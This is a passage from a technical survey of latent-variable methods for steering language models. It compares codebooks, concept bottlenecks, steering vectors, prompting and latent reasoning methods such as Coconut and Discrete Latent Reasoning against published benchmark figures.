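$$\lambda \log p(u \mid \text{previous vectors}) + \log p(c \mid u).$$

The first term keeps the text fluent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the classifier's estimate is $1/(1+e^{-2u})$, where $u$ is a single number. At $u = 0$ the estimate is 0.5 and the gradient of its logarithm is 1, so a step of 0.3 raises the estimate to about 0.65. A discrete topic variable cannot move from "price" to "location" by a gradient step like this.

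Li and colleagues tested five requirements, each with 200 targets and 50 samples per target. They compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, which uses a classifier to steer a word-by-word model, and with GPT-2, which they retrained separately for each requirement. The figures are scores out of 100 for how well each system met the requirement.

| Requirement | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Retrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
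| mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| follow a sequence of word types | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| match a whole grammatical tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| put a given type of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| have a given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Requirements are also easy to combine, because the program only has to add up the log probabilities from several classifiers. When Li and colleagues asked for a fact and a grammatical tree together, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 on the fact and 74.8 on the tree, while FUDGE scored 61.7 and 15.4. Diffusion-LM's text for these combined requests was less natural, though, with a score of 5.92 from a separate language model against 3.52 for FUDGE, where lower is better.

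A user can combine controls by setting several discrete variables at once. This requires no extra computation, but it can produce combinations that hardly ever occurred in training. That may explain the sentence in which posterior control turned Clare Hall, a landmark, into a coffee shop. Gradient-based control can run into the same problem, but its fluency term lets the program trade one requirement against another.

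The results don't show that continuous variables steer better than discrete ones, because Diffusion-LM also differs from its competitors in generating all the words together. Li and colleagues credit this for its success in controlling length and placing phrases at given positions. A word-by-word model can't correct an early mistake in a sentence, while Diffusion-LM can still adjust both the beginning and the end.

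Users of this system can understand the requirement they set, but the latent vectors are as hard to interpret as any others. The classifier links the vectors to human categories, and it has to be trained on labelled examples for each new requirement. The method also aims to condition on a requirement rather than intervene on it, so steering towards Japanese food can bring in other features that Japanese restaurants shared in the training text.

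In 2022, Diffusion-LM was seven times slower than a word-by-word model, even with a reduced number of steps. It also predicted text less well. Its loss was at most 2.28 on restaurant descriptions and 3.88 on short stories, compared with 1.77 and 3.05 for an equivalent Transformer. A larger model and more data reduced the loss on stories to 3.10. Li and colleagues expected further work to solve many of these problems.

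### Editing a bag of words

Fu and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the latent variable out of words. To paraphrase a sentence, their system first predicts related words for each source word and selects a small set of them, the "bag". The decoder then writes a sentence while attending to both the bag and the source. To select $k$ words, the system uses the Gumbel-max method but keeps the $k$ highest totals instead of one. During training, the words of the reference paraphrases serve as targets for the bag.

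A user can read this variable without explanation, even though it has a vast number of possible settings. For a sentence about a man and a bird on a motorcycle, the system used the bag "man, motorcycle, sitting" to write "A man is sitting on a motorcycle". When the bag was changed to "man, motorcycle, riding, road", the system wrote "A man riding a motorcycle on a dirt road".

Fu and colleagues describe the edits as "not quite stable", and the decoder does not have to use the words in the bag. Between 50% and 58% of the words in the output came from the bag. The variable is readable but meets the second condition only in part.

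Their evaluation includes a Gaussian autoencoder. The figures are BLEU scores based on single words and pairs of words, for questions from Quora and for captions that different people wrote for the same picture.

| System | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian variable, no attention | 33.21 | 47.59 |
| no latent variable, no attention | 40.41 | 47.14 |
| no latent variable, with attention | 40.49 | 49.65 |
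| bag of words, with attention | 42.03 | 51.14 |
| bag of words, no gradient from decoder to encoder | 21.18 | 28.35 |
| bag taken from the reference sentences | 61.78 | 75.09 |

The table doesn't support a simple ranking of discrete above continuous. On captions, the Gaussian model did as well as the plain model that also lacked attention. On questions it did much worse, and Fu and colleagues suspect that its two training goals are hard to balance. The bag of words improved on the matching system without a latent variable by about 1.5 points on each collection, but it was trained to choose words using the reference sentences, and the Gaussian variable had no such help.

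Blocking the gradient from the decoder halved the score on questions, which seems to contradict the finding that the summariser's selector worked only when trained separately. But the experiment exaggerates the benefit of training the choice jointly, because blocking the gradient also kept the encoder from learning anything else the decoder needed. The last row shows how much a better choice of words would improve the results. A user who corrects the bag by hand could gain some of that improvement, provided they have a good idea of which words the paraphrase should contain.

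### Codes that people tried to name

Zhao and colleagues went further than most in checking whether people can interpret learned codes. Their dialogue system has all the parts of a hook. A recognition network assigns codes to a reply, a policy network predicts the codes of the next reply from the conversation, and a decoder writes the reply from the conversation and the codes. They gave the recognition network only the reply so that a code would mean the same thing in every conversation, which is the third condition.

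The test compared two versions of the model, each using three variables with five values, so that "How are you?" might become 1-4-2. One version learned codes for reconstructing the reply, and the other learned codes for predicting the neighbouring sentences. The conversations were about navigation, the weather and appointments. Two experts looked at five utterances with the same code and named the code, for example "scheduling". Five other people then saw the name with five new utterances and marked those that fitted. The match rate was 71.3% for the first version and 74.9% for the second.

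Roughly three quarters is good for codes that nobody defined, but about one utterance in four did not fit the name. Some names were also very broad, such as "Requests", which covered both "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please".

The decoder usually responded to the codes. Zhao and colleagues ran each generated reply through the recognition network and counted how often it returned the code that the decoder had received. The match rate varied with the dataset and the type of code, from 57.3% on telephone conversations to 93.5% on task-oriented ones. Extra training raised the range to between 61.3% and 94.8%, but it used the same recognition network as a critic. All these codes came from the policy network, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user selects a code to which that network assigns a low probability.

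In one conversation, a user asks where a friend lives. The version with codes for predicting neighbouring sentences assigned a probability of 0.93 to the code "give location information" and produced the address of someone called Jill. The other version assigned 0.34 to a similar code, and one of its replies was about a hotel. It assigned 0.22 to another code, which led it to tell the user their own address. Someone who could see these codes and their probabilities could at least tell that the second version did not strongly favour one kind of answer.

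### Does discrete mean interpretable?

A discrete code does not necessarily mean anything to a user. In T5VQVAE, the verb "is" had 24 different codes, "are" had six and "animal" had three or four, depending on its role in the sentence. A menu that listed the codes for "is" by number would be useless, and labelling them all "is" would hide whatever distinguishes them in the model.

A continuous variable can be easy to use. Suppose developers collect sentences that people have rated for formality from 0 to 1, and train a generator that takes the rating as an input. A user can then make a message more formal by raising the rating from 0.2 to 0.8. Users can understand a value such as 0.37 without a label because they know it lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

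The dial still has to meet the other three conditions. A dial learned without ratings would probably fail, because it could mix formality with price, like the rotated dials described earlier. In both counterexamples, the presence or absence of ratings matters much more than the number of possible values.

Discrete variables are easier to interpret. With 125 codes, experts can read a few examples of each and try to name them, and an interface can show the text each code would produce. With a vector of 32 numbers, someone first has to find a direction that corresponds to a single property, and there may not be one. But some properties lose information when divided into categories. If the only settings for formality are "formal" and "casual", the user gets two clear names but can't choose the intermediate level that most business emails need, or any other level in between.

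## Discrete codes in large pretrained language models

Most of the generators described so far learned to write and to use $z$ at the same time. A large pretrained language model has already learned to write from an enormous body of text without $z$, and its users steer it by typing instructions. Adding $z$ to such a model raises two problems that hardly arose with the restaurant description generators. The model can already write without $z$, and users may not need it to steer the text.

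### Why a pretrained model leaves the variable unused

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, work out the first problem. They want to split the behaviour of a finished model, $p_\theta(y|x)$, into a router $r(z|x)$, which picks a solution strategy, and a generator $g(y|x,z)$, which writes the solution. These are a hook network and a prediction network under other names. Standard training would use the same lower bound as posterior control, which amounts to minimising

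$$-\log p_\phi(y|x) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p_\phi(z|x,y)\big],$$

where $p_\phi$ is the router and generator taken together, and $q$ is the inference network.

If the generator starts as a copy of the finished model and gives each text the same probability for every value of $z$, the first term is already as low as it can be on average, because the training texts come from the finished model. The second term is zero if $q$ matches the router, since $z$ had no influence on the text and so can't be inferred from it. Training therefore starts near an optimum in which $z$ does nothing. A pretrained model can predict text well without $z$ from the first step, whereas Bowman and colleagues' decoder had to be trained on English before it could do without its latent variable.

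Altabaa and Lafferty trained simple probes on the model's internal vectors and could often tell which strategy a solution was following. The model therefore has the relevant information, but it has no strategy variable that someone could set.

Their remedy uses the finished model as a yardstick. It measures how surprising each token was to that model and concentrates training on the surprising ones, where several continuations were plausible and the solution was probably committing to a strategy. If a four-token solution has surprisals of 1.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, ordinary training gives each token a quarter of the weight, while weighting by surprisal gives the first token 75%. (The full method mixes the two weightings and rescales the result.)

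They tested this on six families of synthetic tasks, such as sorting lists and finding a path through a grid. Standard training produced valid solutions but left $z$ unused, while the weighted version learned values of $z$ that matched the strategies. It is unknown whether the weighted version would work on open-ended problems. Their $z$ is also a continuous vector, and the same region can correspond to different strategies in different kinds of task.

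### Codebooks inside the layers

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave the model no opportunity to ignore the choice. They replaced some of its internal vectors with discrete codes and retrained it to work with them. In most of their language experiments, the codes replace the output of the attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier words. Each head has its own codebook of 10,000 vectors. For every token, the program compares the head's output $a$ with all the codes and passes on the sum of the $k$ codes closest to it in direction:

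$$a \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest cosine similarity to } a.$$

For example, take the vector (0.9, 0.2), the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and $k = 2$. The similarities are 0.98, 0.22 and 0.84, so the rest of the network receives (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). Training uses the straight-through method, as in other quantised models.

With $k = 8$, a head can transmit 91 bits per token. In the larger of the two language models tested, each head normally outputs 64 numbers, which take up 1,024 bits at ordinary precision. Information about the current token can bypass the codes, because this version does not apply them to the other half of each layer. But a Transformer moves information between positions only through its attention heads, so any information the model has about earlier words must have passed through a code, which few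 other designs guarantee.

The price was considerable. The larger model has 410 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codes | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| the same with 64 codes per head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| the same with 8 codes per head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 160 million parameters, no codes | 2.72 | 46.8% |

Adding eight codes per head leaves a model predicting text about as well as one less than half its size, a loss in quality that Tamkin and colleagues call modest. Looking up codes also cut the large model's speed from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with a fast search library. The codes can't be added without also training the model. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%.

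### What happened when researchers switched codes on

Tamkin and colleagues first tested their codes on sequences whose hidden structure they knew, to check whether the codes control anything. A simple machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, generated the sequences by moving at random from each state to one of ten others, and a small Transformer learned to predict the digits. When only one code was active at a time, the network developed codes for particular states. As detectors of those states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

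Replacing one state's code with another's in all the relevant layers shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to what should follow the second state. Changing the code in a single layer had much less effect, because several layers held the same information. A user who changed one code but not its duplicates in other layers might conclude that the code did nothing.

The network with these tidy codes also performed the worst. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were legal, compared with 96.8% without codes. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 95.8% but made the state much harder to read.

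For the Wikipedia model, they looked for codes that stayed active through more than half of a passage, read the passages, and kept the codes that seemed to track a topic. Then they switched them on at every token. The percentages below are shares of texts that mention the topic.

| Topic | No steering | One of a head's eight codes replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
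| football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| film | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The effect is large in the samples. After the opening "The team won", the unsteered model writes about motor racing, while the model steered with the song codes writes that the team won a Grammy for best gospel album. After "The war was fought", the model steered with the video game codes describes the war as "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles".

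As that last sentence also shows, the percentages don't measure whether the steered texts made sense. A text counted as being about video games if it contained the word "game". Tamkin and colleagues give no quality score for the steered texts, and they say that those from their smaller model, which writes children's stories, are often incoherent. The samples were probably small as well, since every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit 40 texts per condition.

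Each code is either on or off, which they argue spares users the trial and error of finding the right strength for an intervention. But the table suggests that users still choose a strength when they decide whether to replace one code in eight or all eight. For songs, that choice made the difference between 32.5% and 85%.

Codes get harder to interpret as models get larger. People could work out what most codes meant in the one-layer story model, but could not do so for many codes in the larger model. Even a code with a recognizable meaning can be awkward to read. One that responded to fighting fired on "the" near "quarrel" but not on "quarrel" itself. The Wikipedia model also has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, which gives it 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes, far too many to list in a menu. "Football" in the table is a bundle of up to 18 codes that researchers found and named by hand.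 A user could be given that bundle as a control, but not the individual codes.

### Named concepts on the way to the output

Concept bottleneck language models start from named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) inserted a layer into the pretrained Llama 3 8B just before the output. Each unit in this layer stands for one labelled concept, such as sports news or a negative review, and a final linear layer turns the units' values into scores for every word in the vocabulary.

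A few concepts aren't enough to determine the next word, so the design adds a bypass, which is a second group of unnamed units. If the unnamed units also encode information about the topic, setting the sports unit has little effect on the text.

Sun and colleagues address this with adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform. A linear classifier is a weak adversary in general, but it is reasonable here because the layer that takes the units as input is also linear.

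To test steering, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the requested class. They measured fluency as perplexity under the original Llama 3 8B, where lower is better. The chance column gives the success rate of a model that ignores the setting.

| Texts | Chance | Steering success, ordinary training | Steering success, with opponent | Perplexity, with opponent | Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama without concepts |
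|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 57% | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 69% | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| news, 4 classes | 25% | 52% | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 7% | 21% | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The two columns for steering success are the best evidence in the paper on how much goes round the concepts. Both versions detected the concept in a prompt equally well, with accuracies between 94% and 99%. Yet on encyclopedia entries the version with an unguarded bypass obeyed the setting in about one text out of five. A developer who had checked only detection would have seen nothing wrong. (The paper describes the unguarded version as close to random, which fits the film reviews but understates the other three results.)

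Sun and colleagues regard the differences in perplexity as unimportant because disfluent text scores around 500. That is fair for the news stories, but the perplexity of the Yelp reviews doubled. The opponent itself also seems to have worsened perplexity on film reviews, where it was 59.2 without the opponent.

The units hold continuous values, so they are not strictly discrete latent variables, but setting one to 100 and the rest to 0 amounts to picking a label. The paper also describes a chatbot with four such units. Two detect whether a question is harmless or harmful, and two set whether the answer is benign or toxic. The chatbot's answers matched the setting in 91% of cases. An operator can use the units to force a safe answer, but anyone with access to them can also force a toxic one.

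Steerling-8B splits each word's score between concepts and a bypass, but this split doesn't measure how often the text changes as requested when someone sets a concept, which is the question in the table.

### Choices that the model learns in pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can include $z$ from the start, before the model has learned to generate text without it. Fleuret argues in *The Free Transformer* that this should make the data easier to model, and gives the example of a string of symbols that each copy the result of a single hidden coin flip, but with some probability of error, say 0.1.

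When the coin shows 1, a model given the coin's value predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 at every step. A model without the coin has to infer its value from the string so far. It predicts another 1 with probability 0.82 after one 1 and 0.89 after two, but 0.5 after a 1 and a 0. A single wrong symbol early on can therefore distort the later predictions of a word-by-word model, but not those of a model that fixes the coin's value first.

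The Free Transformer adds a discrete latent variable at the middle layer of the network. When generating text, it draws one of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ values uniformly at random for each token. During training, an encoder instead reads the whole text and supplies values that suit it. The overhead is small because the encoder shares the lower half of the network and needs only one additional block.

To prevent posterior collapse, training penalises information in $z$ only above a set threshold per token. Fleuret tested four thresholds on artificial 64-character strings. Each string contained a run of eight identical letters at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered through the string as noise. A prompt named the letter.

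The smallest allowance, 1/64 of a bit per token, gave $z$ about one bit for the whole string. This is too little to specify the run's position, which takes 5.8 bits (there are 57 possibilities), and the model behaved as if it had no $z$. With 1/8 of a bit per token, or about eight bits in all, $z$ encoded only the position. When Fleuret reused the same $z$ for several strings, the run appeared within a few places of the same spot each time. With a larger allowance, $z$ also encoded the noise, which takes about another 22 bits. With the largest, the encoder copied the entire string into $z$, and the model then wrote incorrect strings when given random values.

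This clearly shows that setting $z$ can change the output consistently. But Fleuret knew what to look for because he had designed the data. Nobody has identified what each of the 65,536 values means for ordinary text, and the model's design makes it unlikely that they have fixed meanings.

This is because every value is equally likely to be drawn, whatever the input, so the network has to combine the draw with the context to reach a decision. Suppose it should write about price with probability 0.3 for one restaurant and 0.8 for another, and otherwise about location. It could treat the lowest 30% of values as "price" for the first restaurant and the lowest 80% for the second. A draw of 30,000 would then mean location for the first and price for the second. A program can record the draw, but the decision is in vectors higher in the network.

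Latent actions have a different purpose, which is to help fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A language model's actions are normally single tokens, which makes the search slow when a reward comes only at the end of a long answer. *Controlling Large Language Models with Latent Actions* (2025) introduces a learned set of higher-level actions for this fine-tuning. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) traces the idea to robotics, where researchers have videos of robots but no record of the commands, so they infer the actions from what changes in the video.

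That paper extends the method to systems that converse about images. Images paired with text are scarce, so actions learned from them alone might miss much of what a conversation requires. The researchers therefore also learn actions from plain text, using a network that translates between the two kinds of representation and is penalized when a translation there and back doesn't return to its starting point. They value latent actions because these transfer between tasks and make systems easier to control. In this setting, though, the controller is a training algorithm, which can use action 17 even if nobody knows what that action means. A user has to know, so success here would be weak evidence that people can read the actions.

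### Features found after training

All these methods change the model, but two rival techniques leave it unchanged and look for controls in the vectors it already computes.

A steering vector is a direction in a layer's vector space that corresponds to some property. Researchers can find one by averaging the layer's vectors over texts with the property and subtracting the average over texts without it. To steer, the program adds a multiple of this direction $v$ at each step:

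$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Users have to find both the right layer and a strength $\alpha$ that is high enough to have an effect but low enough not to degrade the text.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions at once. It is trained to rebuild a layer's vectors as weighted sums of these directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero. People name each direction by reading texts in which its weight is high, much as Tamkin and colleagues named their codes, and can steer the model by raising that weight.

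Feature directions closely resemble the codes in a codebook, but Tamkin and colleagues list some differences. One is that a feature direction can have intermediate weights, which are ambiguous. A weight of 0.52 might mean that the feature is half present or that the network is half sure of it. A single direction can even represent two features, one with positive weights and the other with negative weights. A code avoids this ambiguity because it always contributes the same vector when active.

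Small weights may also carry information that anyone looking only at the large ones would miss. An inactive code adds exactly zero, so it cannot pass on information this way. But they concede that a network can still give one code several meanings or spread one meaning over several codes, and that on-or-off codes are less suited to graded properties such as sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors have the advantage of describing the model that people use. A codebook model is a retrained, slightly worse version of the original, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

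### The case for prompting

Prompting is an obvious alternative here, as it was for the 2019 summariser, but the studies of built-in choices mostly don't compare against it. Tamkin and colleagues note that some models don't follow prompts and that prompting may sometimes be insufficient, but they report no test of this. Sun and colleagues give no steering score for the fine-tuned Llama without concepts, as if it couldn't be controlled. A model tuned to follow instructions would very probably write a sports story nearly every time when asked, which would beat 85%.

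AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for steering an existing model. An automatic judge rated each text on whether it contained the requested concept, followed the user's instructions, and was fluent. Prompting steered best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

The comparison did not include codebook models or concept bottleneck models, so its result may not apply to choices that developers build into a model. Still, supporters of a method that halves the model's speed or doubles the perplexity of its reviews now need to show a benefit that a one-sentence instruction can't provide.

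Concept units are unlikely to steer a model better than prompts do. They cover only the concepts that developers chose before training, and adding a new one requires more training, while users can prompt for anything they can describe. Prompts also work for people without access to the model's internals, including most users of commercial systems.

A more promising argument is that a user's message can't change a concept unit that the operator has fixed, because the unit's value doesn't come from the text. An operator's instruction reaches the model as text, just as the user's message does, so a clever message may override it. The generator can still ignore the unit, as the version with the unguarded bypass mostly did on encyclopedia entries, but developers can measure how often that happens and train against it.

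The value can also be logged, so an auditor could compare the values the model selected across thousands of texts for which no user requested one. The log's usefulness depends on the model's design. It would hold four numbers for Sun and colleagues' chatbot, but 3,072 code numbers per token for the Wikipedia model with 384 codebooks. A text of 1,000 tokens would produce about three million code numbers, most of them without a name.

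An experiment could test whether built-in choices work better than prompts by taking one instruction-following model and making a second version with named choices. Both would write long texts on the same topics, and in some of them a user would try to change the subject halfway through. The researchers would score how often each text stayed on topic and how good it was. For texts where nobody requested a topic, they would also check whether the logged value predicted what the model went on to write.

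## Choosing and inspecting a reasoning path

The hidden choice is a topic or a field in a restaurant description, but a method in a problem with a correct answer. Altabaa and Lafferty give the example of adding 3, 7, 2 and 8. A model can work from left to right (3 + 7 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20) or in pairs (3 + 7 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 + 10 = 20). Both methods give 20, so someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one the model used.

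A language model can do its intermediate reasoning in written steps, continuous vectors, or tokens from a learned codebook. The choice affects how much the model must generate and what users can read and change.

### Written steps

A chain of thought is a series of steps a model writes before its answer. If $z$ stands for these steps, the probability of an answer is a sum over all values of $z$, as it was for restaurant topics.

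The steps are a latent variable in the strict sense when the training data contain only questions and answers. If the data also include worked solutions, the model learns to write the steps as it learns any other text. In both cases $z$ is a discrete sequence of ordinary words with too many possible values to list. A program can approximate the sum over $z$ by sampling, say, 100 chains and counting how often each answer appears.

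This $z$ suits users well because nobody has to name its values and the stored text records exactly what the model wrote. A user can also edit a step and let the model continue. If the user changes the first step of the sum to 3 + 7 = 11, a model that relies on its steps will continue with 11 + 2 = 13 and 13 + 8 = 21.

But the bypass problem recurs here because the question is still part of the input, so the model may work out 20 directly and ignore the steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that a model may write one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another.

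An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may not have used the edited step, or it may have corrected the error, which most users would want. Tests that insert errors can therefore underestimate how much a model that corrects errors uses its steps.

### Continuous thoughts

Hao and colleagues argue that words are an inefficient medium for reasoning. Most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require real planning, yet the model spends nearly the same amount of computation on each. Their system, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), skips the words. After picking a token, a standard model takes that token's vector $E(\text{token})$ as its next input. Coconut picks no token and takes the network's final vector $h_t$ instead:

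$$\text{standard: } e_{t+1} = E(\text{token picked from } h_t), \qquad \text{Coconut: } e_{t+1} = h_t$$

Training starts with written solutions and replaces the steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. With one vector per step, the solution to the sum would start with a vector in the first stage, followed by "10 + 2 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20". By the third stage, three vectors would come directly before the answer. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector only has to help predict that text and doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

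The hope is that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In one puzzle, Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is both a timpus and a jompus, and the model must decide whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. One correct route goes from jompus to terpus to gerpus. A model that writes "every zumpus is a timpus" and then "every timpus is a lorpus" has reached a dead end.

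GPT-2 models trained to write out their reasoning steps often invented links or reached the wrong category. Coconut became more accurate as it did more of its reasoning in vectors, and Hao and colleagues concluded that it searches several routes in parallel.

### Do the answers depend on the reasoning?

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on Coconut and three later methods. Coconut and CODI train their vectors mainly by supervising the final answer. SIM-CoT also requires a decoder to recover the matching written step from each vector. In these tests, CoLaR trains each vector to match an average over five consecutive tokens of the written reasoning.

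When Cui and colleagues removed all the vectors, accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed for any method except CoLaR, whose accuracy fell to about the 50% expected from guessing. Coconut can therefore solve these puzzles without a search through its vectors. Hao and colleagues could not see this in their comparison, because a Coconut model with fewer vectors wrote out the remaining steps in words. Cui and colleagues suspect that the models rely on superficial cues. In the puzzle about Eva, for instance, "boompus" otherwise appears only in statements about storpuses and someone called Tom, so a model might rule it out without following any chain.

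They then added random noise to the latent representation just before the answer to disrupt the reasoning. For a model that writes out its steps, they added the noise to the vector of the last reasoning token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.2 1B on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on the logic puzzles.

| Method | Maths | Maths with noise | Logic | Logic with noise |
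|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| written steps | 61.7 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

A model that keeps 99.4% accuracy despite the noise can't be relying on what the noise destroyed. Accuracy drops on the maths problems, so the vectors do matter there to some extent, and more so for the two methods with closer supervision.

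The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Cui and colleagues contrast it with the latent methods as a sign that written reasoning is harder to bypass. But the logic puzzles offer two options, so a model that was only guessing would still score about 50%. A score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from giving a usable answer. Going by the paper's figures, the noise was about a hundred times as large as the vectors, so it doesn't resemble a user's edit, such as changing a 10 to an 11. A more relevant test would replace a written step with a plausible wrong one and check whether the answer changes to match.

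Cui and colleagues also examined the idea of a parallel search. They improved Coconut's training, had it do the first steps of each maths problem in vectors, and then randomly sampled 100 completions in words. The 100 completions gave 28 different final answers on average after one vector step and 16 after five. With written first steps, the averages were 9.3 and 1.4. The vectors thus leave more possibilities open than written steps do, but a search that kept adding routes should produce more answers after more steps, and here the number fell.

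The extra variety did not make the model more accurate. After five vector steps, the correct answer was among the 100 attempts for 69% of problems, compared with 44% for written steps. But the most common answer was correct for 39% of problems with vector steps and 44% with written steps. Some of the variety may be uncertainty. If a vector does represent several next steps at once, an interface can't translate it into a single step for the user to check.

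For systems that reason about images, the evidence against continuous vectors is stronger. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set all the latent vectors of the Monet system to one fixed value for every question. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. Monet's unaltered vectors were also very similar for different images. When the researchers gave Monet only these vectors and asked about the image, it did worse than a model guessing from the question text alone.

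They then rewrote Monet's training data so that a model would describe the imagined image changes in words, such as zooming in on an object. This version beat Monet by 4.0 points on one benchmark and 4.9 on another. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such systems, including Monet. In each, at least one uninformative replacement for the vectors left accuracy roughly the same, so the answers depended little on what the original vectors contained, even if other replacements lowered accuracy.

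By contrast, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that continuous vectors encode meaningful reasoning steps, and that shifting them along directions found by probes improves accuracy without retraining the model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, since Cui and colleagues also found that the vectors matter on maths problems. The paper shows that researchers can steer reasoning through continuous vectors, but they first need probes to find the right directions.

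### Codes for reasoning steps

Discrete codes are an intermediate option between words and vectors. Hao and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Wang and colleagues in which the model predicts a planning token, a discrete latent variable, before it writes each reasoning step. For the sum, one token might stand for "combine the next two numbers" and another for "add to the running total". If the tokens had such names and the model's steps matched them, a user could change the plan for one step and still read the step itself.

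*Token Assorted* (2025) replaces runs of 16 reasoning tokens with single codes from a codebook of 1,024. During training, it replaces a random number of tokens at the start of each solution and leaves the rest as text, so the model learns to work with different mixtures of the two. Each code can carry at most 10 bits, less than one bit per token replaced, so it can indicate the kind of passage it stands for but rarely the exact wording.

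In *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025), the codebook is meant to hold a set of reasoning strategies. The model computes several weighted blends of the codebook entries, rather than picking one, and inserts them at a middle layer as "thinking tokens", so a finite codebook doesn't guarantee a discrete choice. A user who wanted a single strategy would have to give one entry all the weight, a setting that may have been rare in training.

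### Discrete Latent Reasoning

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replace the entire written chain of reasoning with codes. They argue that continuous vectors are hard to train and inspect because the text used to supervise them is discrete. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, builds a codebook and teaches a language model to use it.

The codebook comes from about a million written solutions to maths problems. The program renders each solution as an image. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, then converts the image into a short sequence of vectors. A square image 1,024 pixels wide gives 256 vectors and can hold up to 2,048 tokens of text, so each vector covers about eight tokens when the image is full.

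Next, the program adds a little random noise to each vector and replaces it with the nearest of 10,000 codes. The noise helps spread use across the codes. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original text from the codes. At first it also trains on the unquantised vectors, but their share of the loss falls to zero over the first pass through the data.

The 10,000 codes then become new tokens in the language model's vocabulary. At every position the model assigns a probability to each word and each code, so it can generate codes exactly as it generates words. Training has three stages:

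1. *Alignment.* The language model stays fixed, and only the small layers that connect it to the codes learn. They have to make a sequence of codes useful for predicting the written reasoning it came from.
2. *Supervised training.* The model learns to continue a question with the codes for its solution and then the answer.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model produces its own codes, with 32 attempts at each problem. It earns a reward for a correct answer and a small one for the correct format. There is also a process reward: the decoder translates the codes into text, another language model reads the question and this text, and the reward depends on whether that model gets the right answer.

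The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. GSM8K-Aug is a set of school maths problems, and GSM-Hard contains similar problems with much larger numbers. The token counts are for GSM8K-Aug and include vectors and codes.

| Reasoning | Correct on GSM8K-Aug | Reasoning tokens | Correct on GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.4% | 0 | 9.2% |
| continuous vectors (CoLaR) | 40.0% | 39.6 | 9.2% |
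| codes, before reinforcement learning | 47.4% | 6.4 | 13.7% |
| codes, all stages | 62.2% | 6.5 | 19.3% |
| written steps | 83.1% | 119.8 | 52.3% |

With 6.5 codes, the model gets a little over 60% of the improvement that written steps bring on GSM8K-Aug, but less than a quarter on GSM-Hard. The codes' limited capacity may be one reason. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most 13.3 bits, while an arbitrary seven-digit number takes about 23, so a single intermediate result could require nearly two codes.

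Results are similar for a model with eight billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The codes score 54.0% with about 30 tokens, and written steps score 69.4% with about 311. A model that answers directly scores 33.5%. Render-of-Thought, a continuous method that also learns from images of written reasoning, scores 37.8%.

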